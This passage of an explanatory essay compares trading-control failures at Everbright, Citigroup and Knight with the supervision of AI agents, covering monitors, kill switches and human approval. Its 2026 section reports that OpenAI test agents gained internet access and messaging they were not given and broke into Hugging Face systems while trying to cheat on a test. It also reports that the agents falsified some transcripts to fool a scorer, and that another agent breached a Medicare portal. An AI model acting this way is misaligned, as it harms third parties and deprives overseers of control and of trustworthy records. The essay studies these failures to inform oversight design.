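The regulator treated Everbright's sales that afternoon as insider trading, imposed penalties of 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the markets for life. Asian Legal Business reported that one of them challenged his punishment in court and lost. Bloomberg's *Everbright at Risk of Fines as China Seeks to Boost Confidence* (2013) put the firm's estimated loss at 194 million yuan, based on closing prices that day. The penalty was 2.7 times that loss, while Knight's was under 3% of its loss. Most of the difference comes from what Everbright did after the orders had stopped, which a kill switch would not have changed.

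### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's error began with a data-entry mistake rather than a software fault. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order form had separate fields for the value of the sale and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

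The trader checked the total, but because a data feed was down, the system used a price of –1 for the index instead of the real one. The field the trader looked at therefore showed –58,000,000, the number expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The table shows how these limits, and those in Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, affected the mistaken basket.

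| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the basket | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

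The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, stopping any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. An order for $1.9 billion could still pass, and the basket contained hundreds of orders. The $100 million limit on the whole basket was only a soft block.

The system put all its warnings into one pop-up window with 711 lines, 65 of them about hard blocks. Only 18 lines were visible at a time. Reading every line at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes, longer than the incident lasted. The warning about the size of the basket might have been the most useful, but the missing data had affected it too, so it showed that the system could not find the value.

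The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through them, then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion. A shorter list of warnings would have been an improvement, but the final window was already short and showed the right number.

A hard block on the whole basket would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the firm had not introduced it in London. A similar error had occurred in 2004, when Morgan Stanley tried to buy $10.8 billion of shares instead of $10.8 million, according to *NYSE fines Morgan Stanley $300,000 for e-trading error and slams bank's procedures*.

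Citigroup could not have just made its $100 million soft limit a hard one, because a hard limit has to be higher than the largest trade the desk may need. The client's trade that morning had given the firm an exposure of $1.075 billion, so a legitimate sale to offset it could have been much larger than $100 million. Citigroup set its new London limit at $4 billion, which would still let through an order 60 times the intended size. It also cut the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

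The staff who monitored trading for such errors did not stop this one. The team that normally monitored the firm's own trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader sent the order. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. As the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read news reports to find out why. Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

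The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a rapidly growing short position instead of the expected long one. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and lasted until 9:10:30, just under 14 minutes after the orders had reached the trading algorithm. The algorithm had been spreading the sales over the day, an important reason it sold only $1.4 billion in that time. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

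The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about weak trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Knight's reviews had missed SMARS in a similar way.

### Comparing the three errors

The dollar figures for Everbright in this table are arithmetic, using the exchange rate implied by the press reports.

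| | Knight, 2012 | Everbright, 2013 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended trading | $6.65 billion gross position | $1.2 billion bought | $1.4 billion sold |
| Who noticed | Senior staff, then the NYSE | The trader and the exchange | The trader |
| Automatic blocking | None that stopped the excess orders | The 80 million yuan limit failed | $255 billion blocked, $163 billion suspended |
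| Time to stop | About 45 minutes | About 2 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Loss | $460 million | About $32 million (early estimate) | $48 million |

Citigroup's trader took ten minutes to notice that something was wrong, longer than Knight's senior staff, who saw positions building up at the open. But the trader then stopped the orders in less than four minutes, because they came from a basket the trader had just entered. Everbright's trader also knew which program to shut down. At Knight, nobody had entered the excess orders, so staff had to search the firm's systems for their source.

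Automatic blocking made the biggest difference at Citigroup. Without the hard blocks, another $248 billion of orders would have gone to the trading algorithm. Some of those orders would probably have been suspended later, so the saving can't be calculated. Everbright had set a suitable limit in advance, but its software did not enforce it, much as Knight's software did not enforce the $2 million limit on the 33 Account.

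These cases don't show that trading controls usually fail, because firms seldom publish errors that they catch before an order reaches the market, and regulators have little reason to write public notices about them. Suppose ten firms each make 100 serious mistakes. If their controls stop 99% of them, the public may hear about ten failures. If the firms make only 20 mistakes each and the controls stop 95%, the public may also hear about ten, even though these controls let mistakes through at five times the rate.

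## What does the case show about supervising AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal. It may spend hours trading shares, writing software or looking for information without anyone approving each step. Several writers have used Knight as a warning about such programs. The comparison best supports the need for an automatic stop outside the agent. It is less helpful on how to build one, because an agent can look for a way around a barrier, and many of its tasks have nothing like a capital limit.

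### What writers on AI have taken from Knight

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four controls based on the accident: checking new software on every server, deleting dead code, handling alerts in a disciplined way, and automating rollbacks. Either of the first two would have prevented the loss. Better alert handling would have helped only if Knight had treated the 97 emails as alerts, which it did not. An automatic rollback could have spread the fault to the other seven servers sooner than Knight's technicians did.

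The same work covers the Boeing 737 MAX, which offers a better remedy. The aircraft's flight-control software relied on one sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. Before the aircraft returned to service, regulators required the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could repeat the action. For SMARS, the equivalents would be a second count of completed trades and a cap on the child orders for each parent order.

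*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines academic designs for trading agents based on language models. It calls the Knight case "a robustness failure with no attacker", which implies that protecting an agent from false news and hostile messages is not enough. None of the designs describes a pre-trade limit or a kill switch outside the language model.

A limit on an AI agent is more reliable when software outside the model enforces it. Suppose an owner tells an agent never to hold more than $10,000 of shares. If this is only a written instruction, the model can misread it, lose track of its holdings or wrongly conclude that an exception applies. If the broker's software adds up the holdings and rejects any order that would take them over $10,000, none of those errors can breach the limit. Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account was like the written instruction, because it worked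 only if somebody remembered it.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also simulated a market. In one case a single false headline set off a crash, and in another the agents sold because prices were falling. Neither happened at Knight, so the paper's use of Knight is an analogy rather than a finding from its simulation.

The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, stresses that Knight's router was neither malicious nor intelligent and did only what its environment allowed. That is true of Power Peg, but an AI agent may act to change what its environment allows, which is the best reason to be careful when comparing the two.

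Regulators doubt that people can approve everything an agent does. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, told central bankers in her 2026 speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. FINRA warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may not be as predictable as ordinary supervision assumes.

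However, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets FINRA's annual report to mean that FINRA still expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing, and that it warns firms against leaving a system unattended once it is set up. A firm could satisfy both regulators by having people choose the limits and audit the results, which is roughly what the market access rule already requires of brokers.

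### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had not given the agents in these tests internet access or a way to contact one another, but they obtained both. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

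Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems, and staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

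A month before the attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the dates from government documents released in November 2026. The delays in the table are calculated from those dates.

| | Knight | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
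|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | 11 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) |
| Operator knew of it | Within minutes | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Delay | 5 minutes at most | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| How the operator found out | Staff saw positions building up | An alert about other activity | A review of past runs |

OpenAI told the Australian agency about the access on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw the email during a daily check the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September. As with Knight's emails before the market opened, the warning went to an inbox that nobody was watching closely, and the speed of the software did not cause the delay.

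### Where the comparison holds

The agents in July acted faster than anyone reviewed them, but much more slowly than Knight's router, SMARS. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or one every six seconds. SMARS averaged 1,480 executions a second, about 9,000 times the agents' rate. About ten people working around the clock could have reviewed the agents' messages at a minute each. Reviewing everything else the agents did would have taken far more people, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The rates and the estimate of ten reviewers are calculated.

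OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests, so the immediate problem was not a shortage of readers. The incident is more like the 89 minutes before the market opened, when Knight's staff did not act on automated emails about the error, than the 45 minutes after.

Both firms had controls in the wrong places. OpenAI protected its public products and monitored many of its training runs, but had not extended these safeguards to all its internal tests. Knight checked orders in three systems, but not as they left SMARS.

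OpenAI also had earlier warning signs. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and in early July, agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or grasp their significance. Staff repaired the affected service, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Knight had made a similarly narrow repair after its accident with test data in October 2011. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several missed signs, though OpenAI notes that some of them look clearer in hindsight.

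As at Knight, some of the effects on outsiders were permanent. An agent copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and once data has been public, nobody can be sure who has a copy. The harm in Australia was probably small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Power Peg repeated the same mistake, so a check that blocked the sixth child order in the earlier 500-share example would also have blocked the seventh and the thousandth. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, changed their methods. By 8 July, the company had rebuilt the service the agents had been communicating through, and the agents had found another way to use it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had argued that agents would have "even more flexible means" than trading algorithms of exploiting an unstable market. The July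 incident supports the point about flexibility, but it did not involve a market.

An agent that fails to reach its goal in one system can also try another. The agent in Australia first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, published by Asianet Newsable, quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". SMARS also tried other venues when one could not fill an order, but its programmers had written that step, and it could send orders only to trading venues.

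Still, the agents' pursuit of their goals led to one failure that looks a lot like Power Peg's. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, its models had never solved 198, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Like Power Peg with its broken counter, an agent with an impossible task has no point at which to stop unless someone limits its time or attempts. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

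The agents' records were less reliable than Knight's. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. In the cases the team saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not the investigators. But a false record misleads an auditor either way, so a firm needs logs that its agents cannot edit.

Outsiders also had more trouble finding the right person to call when an AI agent attacked Hugging Face than they did in Knight's case. Every order at the NYSE comes from a known member firm, so the exchange could phone Knight within about five minutes. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was, and OpenAI did not say publicly that its models were responsible until 21 July.

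The largest difference is that trading damage can be measured in dollars. A broker can add up its positions and stop trading at a chosen total without knowing what caused them. When an AI agent reads a confidential file, there may be no dollar amount to add up. A firm could count files instead, but a limit of 1,000 a day would not help if the first file contained all the firm's passwords.

Yes/no rules, such as a ban on connecting to outside systems, could also be used. OpenAI had such a rule in July, and the agents got around it. A limit on an agent may therefore have to withstand a program searching for gaps, which the price cap in SMARS did not have to do.

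Capital limits can fail in trading too if many firms use similar agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points to August 2007, when some large funds had to sell shares and the falling prices caused losses at other funds that had similar strategies but no formal connection to them. Suppose 70 firms each give an agent a limit of $100 million, and all the agents misread the same news. Together the agents can build up $7 billion of positions, slightly more than Knight did, without any firm exceeding its limit.

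### How much work can people review?

The use of AI agents to write software provides some evidence of how human review changes as output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect.

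The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer began using AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% rise, while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the increase attributed to AI would be about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10). Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%.

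Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table's counts come from applying the study's percentages to a hypothetical company that began with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| Pull requests a month | Before | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 (89%) | 2,108 (68%) |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 390 (39%) | 651 (21%) |
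| Not reviewed by a person | 110 (11%) | 992 (32%) |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 190 (19%) | 2,604 (84%) |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

A correct change may need no comment, so an approval without one does not prove that the reviewer was careless. AI-written changes also received slightly more human comments than similar changes without AI, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and the researchers found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

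These results have limits. Only the output figures come from a comparison with colleagues, while the review figures show a trend at one company that strongly encouraged AI use. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. As He and colleagues acknowledge, counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects. A two-week check would also have missed Power Peg's broken counter, which caused no known trouble for seven years.

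Even so, the study weakens the idea that human review fails only when systems act as fast as trading software. Developers at this company each produced about 44 pull requests a month, and review still became less thorough.

### Automatic limits or human approval?

Automatic limits can act as fast as the system they control, and people can audit them later without slowing the system down. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes trading firms that combine automatic stops in milliseconds with daily risk reviews and quarterly rule changes. It claims that firms with transparent oversight suffer fewer flash crashes, but supports this with a proposal for stricter regulation, not data. The division of work still makes sense, because people have time to think about a limit when they set it but little time when an agent reaches it.

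OpenAI has moved part of the way towards automatic stops. For its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company wants to eventually have systems that can shut down an agent without waiting for a person.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff no longer have to find the cause before they disconnect, and searching for it was the main source of delay at Knight. But thirty minutes, though short in an intrusion that lasts for days, is a very long time in trading, and the rule would have saved Knight only about $100 million. If the clock had started with the NYSE's call at 9:35, staff would have had to disconnect by 10:05, ten minutes before the orders stopped.

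OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. A test on a known case also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise or whether they would detect a different kind of attack.

Audits can improve later limits on agents, but they are too slow to contain the incident they examine. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR, a research organisation, said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* therefore recommends continuous monitoring instead of scheduled reviews.

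This delay is the main argument for having a person approve irreversible actions in advance. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and ten of them are irreversible, such as deleting a database or sending a large payment. At five minutes each, checking those ten would take a person 50 minutes, while checking all 2,000 would take 167 hours. Firms can reduce the number of checks needed by making more actions reversible, which the law firm Snell & Wilmer recommends for AI systems that respond to security threats.

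Irreversibility alone is not enough to decide which actions need human approval. Almost all of Knight's unwanted trades were irreversible, but each was for about 100 shares. A reviewer who saw one would have had no reason to refuse it, because the harm came from the total. Approval works better for actions that are rare and individually serious. Small actions that add up need an automatic limit on their total, and that limit also has to apply when an agent splits one large action into many small ones.

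The usual objection to human approval is that it becomes routine. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked "OK" on a short final window that correctly showed the order's total, so people can approve mistakes even when the request is clear. The study by He and colleagues is consistent with this worry, although it cannot separate quick approvals from careful ones that needed no comment. They recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. A firm could also occasionally insert a harmless request that a careful reviewer should refuse, and count how many are approved.

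Even an attentive approver may not limit losses. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems in which a language model helps trade options and found that 17 can trade without a mandatory human step. Only three require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration. Thirteen of the 26 can run up a loss with no upper limit, including two broker products that make the customer approve each order.

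Even a single order that a customer has read carefully and approved can expose them to unlimited losses. Suppose an agent asks to sell call options on 1,000 shares for $500, and the customer, who owns none of the shares, approves. The buyer can now demand the shares at $10 each. If the price rises to $15, the customer has to spend $15,000 to deliver shares for $10,000, and loses $4,500 after counting the $500. At $50 a share the loss is $39,500, and it keeps growing with the price. A broker could prevent this by automatically refusing the sale unless the customer already owned the shares.
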